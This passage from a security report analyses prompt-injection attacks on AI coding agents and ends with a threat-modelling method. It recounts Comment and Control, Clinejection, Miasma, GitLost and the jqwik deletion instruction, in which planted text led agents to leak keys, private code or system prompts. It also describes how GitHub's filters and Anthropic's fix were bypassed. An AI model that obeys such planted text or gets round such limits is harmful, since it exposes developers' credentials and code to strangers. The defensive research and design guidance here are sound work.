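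A stronger argument for fixed rules is that people can inspect and tighten them. Once OpenAI knew that the package service forwarded requests, it could close that path for every model at once. Retraining a model after a successful attack gives no comparable assurance that the attack will fail next time. The incident is also evidence against relying on containment alone, since the agents had fewer safeguards of their own than usual.

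### What the restrictions cost

Kolluri and colleagues, who also work mainly at Microsoft, report that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection. They consider that comparison unfair. The protected agents had to finish without help, while the unprotected ones did things that a real product would ask a person to approve. So they counted approvals as well. These are their results for OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025:

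| Agent | Tasks finished without any approval | Approvals needed across all finished tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, a person approves every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia, their new system | 59.1% | about 17 |

Prudentia adds a planner that takes the policy into account, avoids reading untrusted text unless it has to, and can ask for endorsement. Labels reduce human review because a person has to look only at actions that break the policy. With unlimited approvals, the agents finished about the same share of tasks overall.

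That is a good argument against the 30% figure, but only for someone who would otherwise approve everything by hand. Claude Code now uses automatic review by default, which rarely interrupts the user. By comparison, an agent that can finish only 59% of its tasks alone seems to need a lot of human attention.

No attacks succeeded in these tests, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would reject any harmful action they were asked about. Anthropic's testers mostly didn't reject such actions. Being asked less often may make people more careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

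Costa and colleagues found that FIDES completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent when its policy checks were switched off. With the checks on, most of the loss comes from actions that the policy forbids. Kravchenko and colleagues report that APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

None of these figures come from programming tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, office work and messaging, and APPA's tests used general agent threats and company workflows. Prudentia needed no approvals on another benchmark, but the tasks there were only to post a comment or vote for a post, which an agent can do without reading anything hostile. Coding depends much more on what the agent reads, so the loss there is probably larger.

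The security guarantee also depends on somebody labelling the data correctly and writing the right policy. It assumes that the user, the tools and the tool descriptions can be trusted, so it doesn't cover a malicious MCP server. Even labelling is difficult for a coding agent, because a project's own files look trustworthy but strangers may have written many of them, and its dependencies come from people the developer has never heard of.

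### When the job is to act on a stranger's text

A developer could object that a coding agent can't do its job unless it may act on the text it reads, such as an error message that shows what to change or documentation that shows which function to call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts much of this objection. It notes that learning to use a library from a web page means following new instructions found in data, and that a rule against doing so would be too strict for many tasks.

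Most of what a coding agent does with such text doesn't need to affect anything outside a disposable sandbox, though. The agent can follow a stranger's advice, install the suggested package and run the tests in a sandbox that contains no secrets and has no route out. If the advice is malicious, the attacker controls only the sandbox. Browsers similarly run strangers' programs but restrict what each can access. With this setup, the strict rule has to apply only at the few points where something leaves the sandbox.

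Some tasks can't be done within these limits. An agent that investigates a fault in a live system needs access to that system, and a fake error report can reach the agent while it has that access. Endorsing specific content as trusted can cover some of these cases. A company might also accept signed documentation from a known publisher more readily, although a signature only proves who wrote the text, and its advice could still be unsafe.

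The code the agent writes has to leave the sandbox, because it is what the developer asked for. A hijacked agent can put a backdoor in that code, and none of the limits described here would detect it. Labels could at least mark the change as derived from a stranger's text, so that the team reviews it as it would a stranger's contribution. How much this helps depends on how carefully the team reviews such contributions.

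## Attacks on real projects and on agents in build pipelines

Researchers carried out nearly all of the attacks described so far, including Tenet's fake error reports, which reached agents at real companies. Criminals may not need these attacks, since they can already fool job candidates, as in Contagious Interview, or publish packages that run malware on installation. The urgency of the problem depends on what outsiders have planted and whether it has harmed anyone, which demonstrations can't show.

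### Comment and Control

A build pipeline is probably the easiest place for a stranger to reach an agent. GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, can start a job whenever somebody opens an issue or a pull request. If the job runs an agent, opening the issue or pull request both delivers the attacker's text and starts the agent, so the attack is zero-click even in the strict sense used for phones. The job often holds access keys too, including at least the API key for the model.

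In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks of this kind on agents from three vendors, under the name "Comment and Control". ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

| Agent | What starts it | What it could use | What leaked | The vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | A stranger opens a pull request | Any tool, and all of the job's keys | Anthropic and GitHub keys, in a public comment | Blocked one program and added security advice |
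| Gemini CLI Action | A stranger opens an issue and comments on it | Its usual tools and a Google key | The Google key, in a public comment | Added warnings to the model's instructions |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | A maintainer assigns it a stranger's issue | A shell, behind three protections | Four credentials, in a pull request | Promised to look into further restrictions |

Planted text deceived the model in all three cases. The Copilot case is the most instructive because GitHub had also limited what a deceived agent could do, and each limit relied on a false assumption. One filter removed keys from the agent's shell, but other programs on the same machine still had them. A scanner checked outgoing changes for keys but recognised them only in their usual form. The network limits allowed traffic to GitHub, where an attacker can read a public pull request.

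The fixes were narrow. Anthropic rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.4, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan argues that a review agent should have only the tools it needs, because blocking one program leaves other ways to reach the same keys. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Google added warnings but did not change Gemini's tools, and that Guan did not try to fully bypass Anthropic's fix. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid Guan $500.

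Comment and Control demonstrates an attack but doesn't establish how many projects were exposed. By default, GitHub withholds keys from jobs that run on a pull request from a stranger's copy of the project, so pull requests put a project at risk only if it has relaxed that rule. The rule doesn't cover jobs that start when somebody opens an issue, which is apparently how an outsider got into Cline.

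### Clinejection

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025 its team set up a job in which Claude sorted new issues. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands in it. The job's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues but not change the project.

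The team had assumed that these permissions kept the issue-sorting job from affecting its releases. But GitHub lets a project's jobs share a cache of files that they reuse to save time. Somebody who controlled the issue-sorting job could tamper with cached files that the nightly release job, which held the keys for publishing Cline, would load later.

The researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January. He wrote again three times and received only a ticket number, according to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026). Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes. Cline also began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. Two days later, it told Khan it had revoked every old key.

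On 17 February, someone used that key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, the personal agent. Rescana reports about 4,000 downloads, some of which may have been automated. OpenClaw is not malware, and Cline reports that nobody accessed any user data. In The Hacker News, Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs rates the impact as low, partly because the package installed OpenClaw without starting its background service.

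The attacker's choice of package limited the impact more than any defence did. The release job also held keys for the marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension, which could be used to publish the main version as well as the nightly one. If the attacker had used those keys before Cline replaced them, a malicious update could have installed itself for everyone with automatic updates turned on.

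It is still unclear whether the attacker was a criminal. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) dates a hostile issue on Cline's project to 28 January, 12 days before Khan went public. The attacker had copied the wording from a test project that Khan had left visible. The same account had just tried a different attack on another company's repository for bug hunters, so Bargury concludes that the attacker was probably hunting for bounties.

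The evidence linking the hostile issue to the stolen key is strong but circumstantial. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude followed the planted text every time. Khan also found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's cache between 31 January and 3 February, shortly after the hostile issue appeared, but could not confirm that the attacker had got in through the issue-sorting job. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited that job. If so, text that misled a model led to the public release of an unwanted package.

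Rizwan describes Cline's original set-up as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent and stopped its release jobs from using the cache. It also replaced its long-lived npm key with credentials tied to individual pipeline runs.

### Miasma

Miasma is a worm, malware that spreads itself by stealing developers' keys and using them to infect more projects. On 5 June 2026, somebody used a contributor's compromised account to add five files to durabletask, a Microsoft project on GitHub. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, analysed the change for StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines. One file contained the malware, and each of the other four was meant to start it through a different tool.

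The attack had to deceive the model in only one of the four tools, Cursor. The file for Cursor contained text telling the agent that running the program was necessary to set up the project. The files for Claude Code and Gemini CLI defined start-up hooks, which run when a session begins, and the file for VS Code defined a task that runs when a folder opens. The attackers presumably preferred configuration where they could use it, because hooks and tasks run regardless of the model's output.

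The attackers could already change the project's source code, but planting configuration let them reach people who opened the project without installing or running anything. Regular contributors were probably the most exposed, since they had already trusted the folder and the vendors treat that trust as covering later changes.

The same day, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Kurmi documents a malicious change in only one of them, though some reports, including one in The Hacker News, describe all 73 as compromised. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, which lists the repositories, calls the evidence connecting the shutdown to the worm circumstantial. GitHub may have disabled many of them as a precaution.

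Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded content from the affected repositories. It didn't say whether any had lost keys. The best-documented harm came from the shutdown. One of the disabled repositories contained a component that other companies' pipelines use to deploy software, and those pipelines stopped working. Microsoft later said it had restored the repositories after a review, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026).

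The infection may have reached durabletask through a coding agent. Attackers had already published malicious versions of its package in May, and StepSecurity links the same contributor account to both incidents. The Hacker News gives three possible explanations: the contributor never replaced the stolen keys, had new ones stolen by opening an infected project in an AI coding tool, or wasn't involved because the attacker forged the author's name.

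### Packages with start-up hooks

Attackers had used Claude Code's start-up hooks a few weeks earlier. SafeDep's *Claude Code Hook Backdoors* dates the discovery of five malicious npm packages to 13 May 2026. Their names imitated those of real packages, including two from Microsoft. Singh's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* explains that each contained a program that ran on installation and tried to steal keys, and a hook that ran the program again whenever a Claude Code session started. Claude Code ran the hooks as designed, and the attack used no text meant to deceive the model.

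The hook may have fired less often than Singh suggests. Singh, who works for SafeDep, a firm that sells package-screening tools, says the hook would fire in every session in the affected project. Claude Code normally reads settings from the project that the developer opens, and the hook was in the package's own folder, so it would have fired only if somebody started the agent inside that folder or copied the settings into the main project. The attackers didn't need the agent to steal keys, because the program that ran on installation didn't depend on the hook.

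Later campaigns put the hooks where they would work. In August, *ChainDrop* (Fogel, 2026) described a campaign that used stolen credentials to add Claude Code hooks and VS Code tasks directly to some victims' projects. A worm found in October did something similar, according to ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*. Researchers at the security firm JFrog traced it to 42 repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners and found activity going back to July. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) reports on another npm worm, which used a fake MCP server to infect Claude, Cursor and VS Code.

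### A maintainer's instruction to agents

In May 2026, Johannes Link, who objects to generative AI, planted hostile text in jqwik, a library he maintains for testing Java programs. During every test run, version 1.10.0, released on 25 May, printed an instruction for AI agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. The instruction was hidden from people using a terminal but visible to agents reading the test output.

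Link denies having hidden the line. In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), Link explains that it was meant to irritate people who used the library with agents, and that the release notes and user guide warned against such use. Link's stated reason for making the line invisible in terminals was not wanting to look at it. The warning matters in judging who was at fault, but a developer whose agent updated the library automatically might never have read it.

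This attack could work only by deceiving a model, and it is uncertain whether it ever worked. The Executive Brief's *Jqwik’s May 25 stdout order wiped bot-made tests* says that agents obeyed the instruction and deleted tests, but it names no affected project. Current models usually refuse such blunt commands. Version 1.10.1 of jqwik replaced the instruction with a statement that agents may not use the library.

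### Hostile text found in public

Attackers also plant text meant to deceive models, though this seems to be rare. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, the study of hidden text on GitHub, covered 145 million issues, pull requests and comments, according to HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*. Of the 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI, 67% came from projects coordinating their own agents, and 43 were attacks on someone else's agents. The study reports about one attack per 3.3 million items. Most attacks targeted agents that sort issues, review changes or run in pipelines.

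The most common goal, in 44% of the attacks, was to steal credentials. The same share targeted repositories of large vendors such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, which suggests that some of the attackers were researchers hoping for a bounty. When the study's team replayed the 43 attack texts against five models, four never followed the malicious instructions. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, tried to carry out eight of the attacks. Luna is a small, fast model of the kind a project might choose for sorting large numbers of issues, so the agents that strangers can reach most easily may also be the most likely to follow malicious instructions.

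Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that in October, Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, found a hostile instruction file on a customer's computer. The file was written as ordinary engineering guidelines but was meant to make Codex install a malicious package. This was a real attempt, but Forever's software stopped the installation and no harm was confirmed.

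In Forever's tests, Codex followed the file more than 90% of the time, although it refused short requests to install a package. A website can save such a file to a computer's Downloads folder without asking, but nobody knows how this one got there. The attack also required that the user had already used Codex in that folder, because Codex follows instruction files only in trusted folders. Forever says about half of its customers run a coding agent in their Downloads folder, which is probably not typical of developers in general.

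Malware authors have also tried to deceive the AI models that scan for malware. The Hacker News reports that a branch of the Miasma campaign put text in its code to mislead these scanners. The text was meant to help conventional malware avoid detection, not to take over a developer's agent.

### Whether easier routes suffice

On developers' own machines, attackers mostly don't need to manipulate a model, because easier methods work. Two incidents in October did not require it. In one, attackers published a malicious version of an npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolation, on 8 October. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the malware ran during installation, outside Tensorlake's isolation. Researchers detected it within about 11 minutes.

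Three weeks later, somebody published a tampered version of the Claude Code extension on Open VSX, the marketplace that Cursor and several other editors rely on. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026), the extension installed a lasting back door as soon as the editor loaded it. Cursor said that the extension was available for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users. The attackers exploited people's trust in the Claude Code name and did not use the agent itself.

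An installation script is more dependable for an attacker than planted text, because a model may refuse to follow the text or never read it. But the attacker first has to get developers to install something, often by stealing the publishing key of a package they already use. Miasma's configuration files likewise depended on a compromised account. Opening an issue on a public project requires only a GitHub account, so an agent in a build pipeline may be the easier route for an attacker without stolen keys. In Cline's case, this route apparently led to a publishing key, which attackers need for the other campaigns.

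That makes pipelines the more urgent problem, even though the confirmed harm from deceived agents is still small. It also means each kind of attack can enable the other. For example, an attacker could steal a key by deceiving one project's agent, then use it to publish malware that runs without deceiving anyone.

### Why the counts are unreliable

A hijacked agent uses the developer's account and genuine keys, so a log of its actions looks much like a log of the developer's. To tell them apart, an investigator needs a record of what the agent had read. Even then, the planted text may have disappeared. Whoever posted the hostile issue on Cline's project closed it within about five minutes and retitled it "user error". Somebody later deleted it, and Bargury recovered it only from a public archive of GitHub activity.

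Checking for misuse of a key can also fail to reveal that it was stolen. Before the unauthorised release, Cline audited its published versions and correctly found nothing wrong with them, but the attacker already had the key and had not yet used it.

Public records leave out many of these flaws. The main catalogue gives each flaw a CVE identifier, which security teams use to track it. According to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, the Comment and Control flaws had no CVE entries, although all three vendors had confirmed them. Vendors often treat these reports as design limitations or user decisions, and a customer's mistake in setting up a pipeline doesn't clearly belong in a catalogue of product flaws.

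Searches for hostile content can also miss attacks. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* counted hidden text, so it would miss the attack on Cline, whose instructions were in a visible issue title. JFrog at first found traces of the October worm in 26 repositories. The main files there looked almost empty because they were too large for GitHub's usual tools to display. A different search method revealed the malware, and checking the owners' other projects brought the total to 42.

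Other figures are probably too high. Only one malicious change has been documented in the 73 disabled Microsoft repositories, so counting them all as infected would inflate the total. Attackers also reuse code from other campaigns, so researchers may report the same activity under several names. Mishcon de Reya links the Tensorlake package to the Shai-Hulud worm, from which Miasma also descends, while the security firm Socket noted similarities to ChainDrop.

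## How to build a threat model for an agentic developer tool

A product team can work out what a stranger's text could make its own agent do and record this in a threat model. It can't choose its defences by looking up which attacks are most common, because nobody can yet count attacks on coding agents reliably. A gap in the threat model can lead a team to dismiss a real attack. Cursor first rejected Cato's working attack because Cursor's own threat model didn't account for misuse of MCP servers.

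### The method

1. List the assets, including every credential within the agent's reach, what it opens and when it expires.
2. List every source of text that the model reads, and who can write to it.
3. List every tool, and the worst effect it could have if an attacker chose the arguments.
4. List everything that starts the agent, including events that no user causes.
5. Draw the paths that lead from text a stranger can write, through one or more tools, to a harmful effect.
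6. For each path, name the control that stops it.
7. Assume that the user does everything right and the model obeys the attacker. Check which controls still hold.
8. Record what each remaining control assumes, who has to make that assumption true, and whether that person can see what they need to do so.

The lists are easy to leave incomplete, but a formal description of the agent helps to find the gaps. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent as (L, T, Σ), where L is the language model, T is its set of tools and Σ is the text in the model's context. T includes both built-in and external tools (T = T_built ∪ T_ext). When the agent uses a tool, the tool's description, the arguments and the result all become part of Σ.

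The list of sources should include anyone who can get text into Σ. A team will probably remember files and web pages, but may forget tool descriptions, which the operator of an MCP server writes. The agent's own earlier comments and notes are also a source, since a stranger's text may have influenced them.

Arguments can carry information out as well. Xie and colleagues gave agents an external tool with a required field for the agent's hidden instructions. Models that tend to refuse direct requests for those instructions filled in the field as if it were an ordinary form. With three of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, this leaked instructions from every agent they tested. So a tool that only looks things up can also send data to whoever runs it, and a team should list it as a way out. (Their attacker first has to trick the user into connecting the malicious tool, a mistake that zero-click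 attacks don't need. The description of the agent is useful without that assumption.)

It also helps to record what each source may legitimately decide. Fu and colleagues note that a test server has the authority to report its own failures but none over the files or keys of the developer who called it. A team that had recorded this for Sentry would have seen the problem with the fake error reports, which let visitors choose the command for fixing a crash when they should only be able to report it.

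Maloyan and Namiot add two checklists, one of attacker capabilities and one of attacker goals. The weakest attacker can only post content, a stronger one can also publish tools or skills, and the strongest can also intercept network traffic. The goals are stealing data, inserting malicious code, gaining privileges, disrupting work and keeping access for later. Disruption deserves more attention than it usually gets. Fu and colleagues built a malicious service that returned instructions to keep retrying, and the agents used over 2,000 times as many tokens as on the harmless version of the task.

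The list of triggers should cover start-up hooks, background plugin updates and scheduled jobs as well as prompts. Events that strangers can cause, such as a new issue, matter most because attackers can use them without any action by the user.

### Where the views would disagree

None of the views in the earlier sections gives a reason to object to listing the assets, tools and triggers, but the list of sources is more contentious. A vendor that treats trusting a folder as accepting its contents would not count project files as text from strangers. That is reasonable for code the team wrote or reviewed, but not when a maintainer checks out a stranger's branch, so the list should include the conditions under which project files count as text from strangers.

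People who want agents to resist hostile text would count the model's training and automatic review as controls, while people who want to contain a hijacked agent would count neither. Assuming that the model obeys the attacker seems to favor containment. A defender of resistant models could fairly object that this assumption treats a model that withstood 720 attacks the same as one that gave in to nearly all of them.

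The assumption is used to sort controls, not to estimate how often models obey. In Xie and colleagues' terms, it replaces L with the attacker, who can then read everything in Σ and call anything in T. The only remaining controls are the limits that ordinary software places on the tools. If a path has no such limit, it is protected only when the model resists the attack, so the team knows that the attack success rate matters there and that repeated attempts will make a breach more likely.

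This step has support beyond the firms that sell containment. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, in comments on agent security to the US standards agency NIST, all argued for at least one deterministic control outside the model. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security products, but the Frontier Model Forum represents companies that build the models.

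"The user does everything right" can only mean that the user acts sensibly on what the product shows them. A permission prompt that states the real effect passes this test in principle, but the team should record the assumption that users will still read the prompts after seeing fifty of them. The GhostApproval prompts fail outright because they named the wrong file.

The last step returns to the argument about fault. A vendor and a customer can more easily agree on whether the customer could have seen a risk than on who should bear it in principle, which they may never settle.

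### A triage agent for a team of 50

Suppose a company of 50 people maintains a public project that customers install as a package, and keeps its other code in private repositories under the same GitHub organisation. An agent starts in the build pipeline whenever somebody opens an issue. It reads the issue, searches the web for similar problems, tries a fix and runs the tests. Then it comments on the issue and opens a pull request, which a developer must approve before merging.

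The company is invented, but its design choices are common. The agent acts on GitHub with a token that lets it read all of the organisation's repositories and write to the public one. It has a shell and unrestricted internet access, and the model's API key is in the same environment. The agent's job shares a cache with the release job, which holds the key for publishing the package.

| Path | Source, and who can write it | Tools involved | Control in this design | Residual risk if the model obeys the attacker |
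|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code leak | Issue (any GitHub user) or web page (anyone) | Read repositories; post a comment or request a page | The model's training | The attacker can publish any private repository |
| Key theft | Issue or web page | Shell; web requests | The model's training | The attacker gets the model key and the GitHub token |
| Poisoned release | Issue or web page | Shell; shared cache | The agent's job has no publishing key | The attacker may reach the key through the release job |
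| Test-job theft | Issue, web page or error message (also the authors of dependencies) | Edit code; open a pull request | GitHub withholds keys from strangers' pull requests | The rule may not apply, because the pull request comes from the team's own account |
| Backdoor | Any source | Edit code; open a pull request | A developer reviews the change | Whatever the reviewer misses reaches customers |
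| Runaway cost | Issue or error message | Any tool, repeatedly | A spending cap | The attacker can use up the budget and stop the agent |

The private code leak has already worked on a real product. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes GitLost, an attack that the security firm Noma demonstrated on GitHub's Agentic Workflows. Noma's test agent started when somebody assigned an issue, then read the issue. It could post a comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Text in a public issue got it to copy private content into a public comment.

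GitLost caused harm by combining two permitted actions, reading a private repository and posting a comment. It didn't need secrets or direct writes, which GitHub's design denies the agent. A comment-only workflow therefore limits the damage to "a bad comment" only if the agent has no private information to include in it.

Any team can close the attack path to private repositories by removing the agent's access to them. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the researchers said the flaw can't be fixed in code, but that is true only of the model's tendency to follow instructions in an issue.

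The poisoned release follows what apparently happened to Cline, but the test-job path is less obvious. GitHub's rule for strangers' pull requests may not cover an agent that works on a branch inside the project. If the agent's token can start other jobs, the tests may run the proposed code with the team's keys before any developer has done the review that was meant to be the control.

### Changing two design choices

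The team could first restrict the token to the public project. The agent then couldn't leak private code, whatever instructions the issue contained, because the token wouldn't give it access to that code. But it also could no longer consult the private server code that might explain a customer's bug.

The team could also keep keys and write access away from the agent. The agent would run in a disposable container, and a proxy outside the container would add the model's API key to requests. The agent could only propose comments and pull requests. A separate job would check them and submit them from an account with no more permissions than any member of the public has.

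In Agentic Workflows, GitHub separates the jobs in much the same way and filters the agent's proposals by fixed rules. For instance, a workflow can allow at most three pull requests per run and remove web addresses from the text. These rules apply whether or not an attacker controls the agent.

| Path | Original design | Narrower token only | Separated keys and writes only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
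| Private code leak | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Key theft | Open | Open, but the token is worth less | Closed | Closed |
| Poisoned release | Open | Open | Closed if release jobs load nothing the agent could alter | The same |
| Test-job theft | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Backdoor | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |
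| Runaway cost | Capped | Capped | Capped, with fewer unwanted comments | The same |

Separating keys and writes closes more paths, but only the narrower token would have stopped GitLost, and it leaves most of the other paths open. With both changes, the agent can still search the web fairly freely, because a hijacked search could reveal only what is already public. In terms of Willison's lethal trifecta, the team has removed the agent's access to private data and kept the other two capabilities.

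Neither change addresses the backdoor, since the agent's job is to propose code. They also don't stop somebody from opening hundreds of issues to start hundreds of runs. A per-run limit doesn't help against this. A daily cap limits the spending, but an attacker can use up the cap and make the agent unavailable for the rest of the day. That is probably acceptable for a triage agent, because people can read the issues themselves in the meantime.

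The team might prefer to keep strangers' text away from the agent altogether. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter with five levels of trust. Merged changes rank highest, followed by content from the project's owners, members and collaborators. Content from other contributors comes next, then content from people with no history on the project, and finally content from blocked users.

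GitHub sets the filter to the second level by default on public repositories. At that level, a triage agent would miss the bug reports from new users that it is meant to read, so the team would have to lower the setting. The filter suits an agent that starts work only after a maintainer has looked at an issue.

The levels also depend on where text is stored rather than where it came from. Everything in a private repository counts as approved, so if a support tool copies customers' messages into private issues, a stranger's words count as approved too. Planted text that a reviewer overlooked would get the highest level once somebody merged it.

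### Who bears the remaining assumptions

| Assumption | Who has to make it true | Whether they can see what they need |
|---|---|---|
| The token opens only the public project | The person who creates it | Yes, if they check the token itself |
| The container hides every file that holds a secret | Whoever builds the container | Mostly; its users can't easily check |
| Release jobs load nothing the agent could alter | Whoever maintains the pipeline | Only if they know that jobs can share a cache |
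| Test jobs treat the agent's pull requests as a stranger's | Whoever maintains the pipeline | Yes, by looking at which keys a test run receives |
| The reviewer will notice a backdoor | The developer who merges | Partly; they see the code but not what the agent read |

GitHub's filter has a separate setting for which repositories the agent may read, and omitting it allows all of them. A person checking the configuration would see nothing wrong, because the missing setting doesn't appear there. Limiting which repositories the token can access is safer, since it doesn't depend on someone remembering the setting.

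Containers also depend on a similar list being complete. GitHub found that coding agents need compilers and other programs from the host machine, so its design lets the agent see the host's files read-only and covers selected folders with empty ones. This protects secrets only in the folders somebody thought to cover. The people who built the container are much better placed than a 50-person customer to check whether any folders were missed.

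The reviewer's row is the easiest for the team to improve. GitHub logs network traffic at the firewall and tool calls at the gateway, so the team could use those logs to list, in each pull request, the issues and pages the agent read. A reviewer who sees that a new dependency came from a forum post would have a reason to check it more closely. A company this small may have nobody who reads security logs every day, so putting the information in the pull request is more realistic than expecting someone to look for it.

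### STRIDE and ATLAS

Several established frameworks cover parts of this work. STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, lists six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. To use it, a team diagrams its system and considers each kind of threat for every component and connection.

Five of the six are easy to find in the triage example. A backdoor is tampering, the leak is information disclosure, and a drained budget is denial of service. Repudiation means someone can deny having done something, which applies whenever the agent acts under a developer's account. Spoofing covers text that the agent mistakes for the user's words.

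Elevation of privilege is the difficult STRIDE category to apply. An ordinary diagram shows an issue filed in the repository as data flowing into a program, and nobody has tampered with that data, since the attacker was allowed to write the issue. To catch the main threat, a team has to draw the model as a component that may turn any input into any tool call its permissions allow. STRIDE works well after that, but its six categories don't include this step. STRIDE also doesn't cover who is responsible for each assumption.

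MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, helps a team find attack paths it hasn't thought of. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in November 2025, up from 66 a month earlier. The security firm Zenity helped write 14 entries on agents, including one on poisoning an agent's context so that the effect persists. Another entry, on modifying an agent's configuration, matches what SymJack did.

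MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) explains that each technique is also graded by the evidence for it. "Feasible" means that it worked in research, "demonstrated" that it worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker used it in a real incident. The private code leak would count as "demonstrated". The poisoned release would count as "realized" if Cline's attacker did get in through the issue-sorting job. A team with little time could use the grades to decide what to fix first, but incident counts are unreliable, so the lack of a "realized" grade is only weak evidence that attackers haven't used a technique.

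ATLAS can also show where several attacks depend on the same step. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, February 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving the OpenClaw agent to find such chokepoints. In the triage design, the chokepoints are the token and the shell. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) values ATLAS mainly as a shared vocabulary, because teams without one tend to overlook risks or treat them as boxes to tick. However, ATLAS does not describe a particular team's tokens, caches and reviewers.

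### OWASP's list and its scores

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published by a non-profit that issues guidance on software security, describes ten risks, most with an example from a real case. The most relevant to the triage agent are goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply chain flaws, unexpected code execution and poisoned memory. Another entry covers agents whose confident explanations get people to approve harmful actions, a risk a team could easily miss if it thought only about the agent.

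The categories describe parts of an attack, so one attack path usually falls into several. OWASP lists EchoLeak under goal hijacking and the attack through GitHub's MCP server under supply chain flaws, although both used planted text to leak private data. If a team assigns each category to a different person, nobody may be responsible for the whole path.

The list also comes with a principle called least agency. As the security vendor Aikido summarises it, a team should give an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Besides limiting permissions, this covers whether the agent should start by itself. The 50-person team could let the agent label new issues automatically but write code only when a maintainer asks.

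OWASP's AIVSS scores agent risks by starting from a CVSS 4.0 score, adjusting it for ten factors that make agents riskier, and then allowing for the mitigations in place. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March. OWASP lists its core risks from most to least severe, as judged by experts, with tool misuse first and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions last. That order fits the view that an agent's tools limit how much harm a hijack can do, though the listed risks deliberately overlap.

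A score can help a manager compare the triage agent with other risks in the company, and AIVSS at least takes mitigations into account. But a single number for the whole agent would hide the most important result here, that each design change closes different paths. AIVSS also inherits CVSS's difficulty in scoring flaws that planted text can reach by many routes. OWASP cautions about ordinal scales, on which a risk rated 4 is worse than one rated 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding up such ratings gives a figure that looks more exact than it is.

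### What NIST has published in 2026

NIST's work on agents is mostly unfinished. (Its newer documents say "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the new term.) *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, May 2026) reported wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The report summarises what others told NIST and is not guidance.

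NIST is developing more specific guidance through *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, a project to adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. The project plans one set for single agents and another for groups of agents. By 20 October it had posted only an annotated outline for predictive AI, so a team building a coding agent can't use it yet.

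The most useful document so far is NIST's set of ten principles for agent identity and authorization, published on 27 October and covered in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, an agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for, and access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should be recorded in a log that it can't alter. NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which supports testing each path with an obedient model. It also concedes that current standards don't meet every principle.

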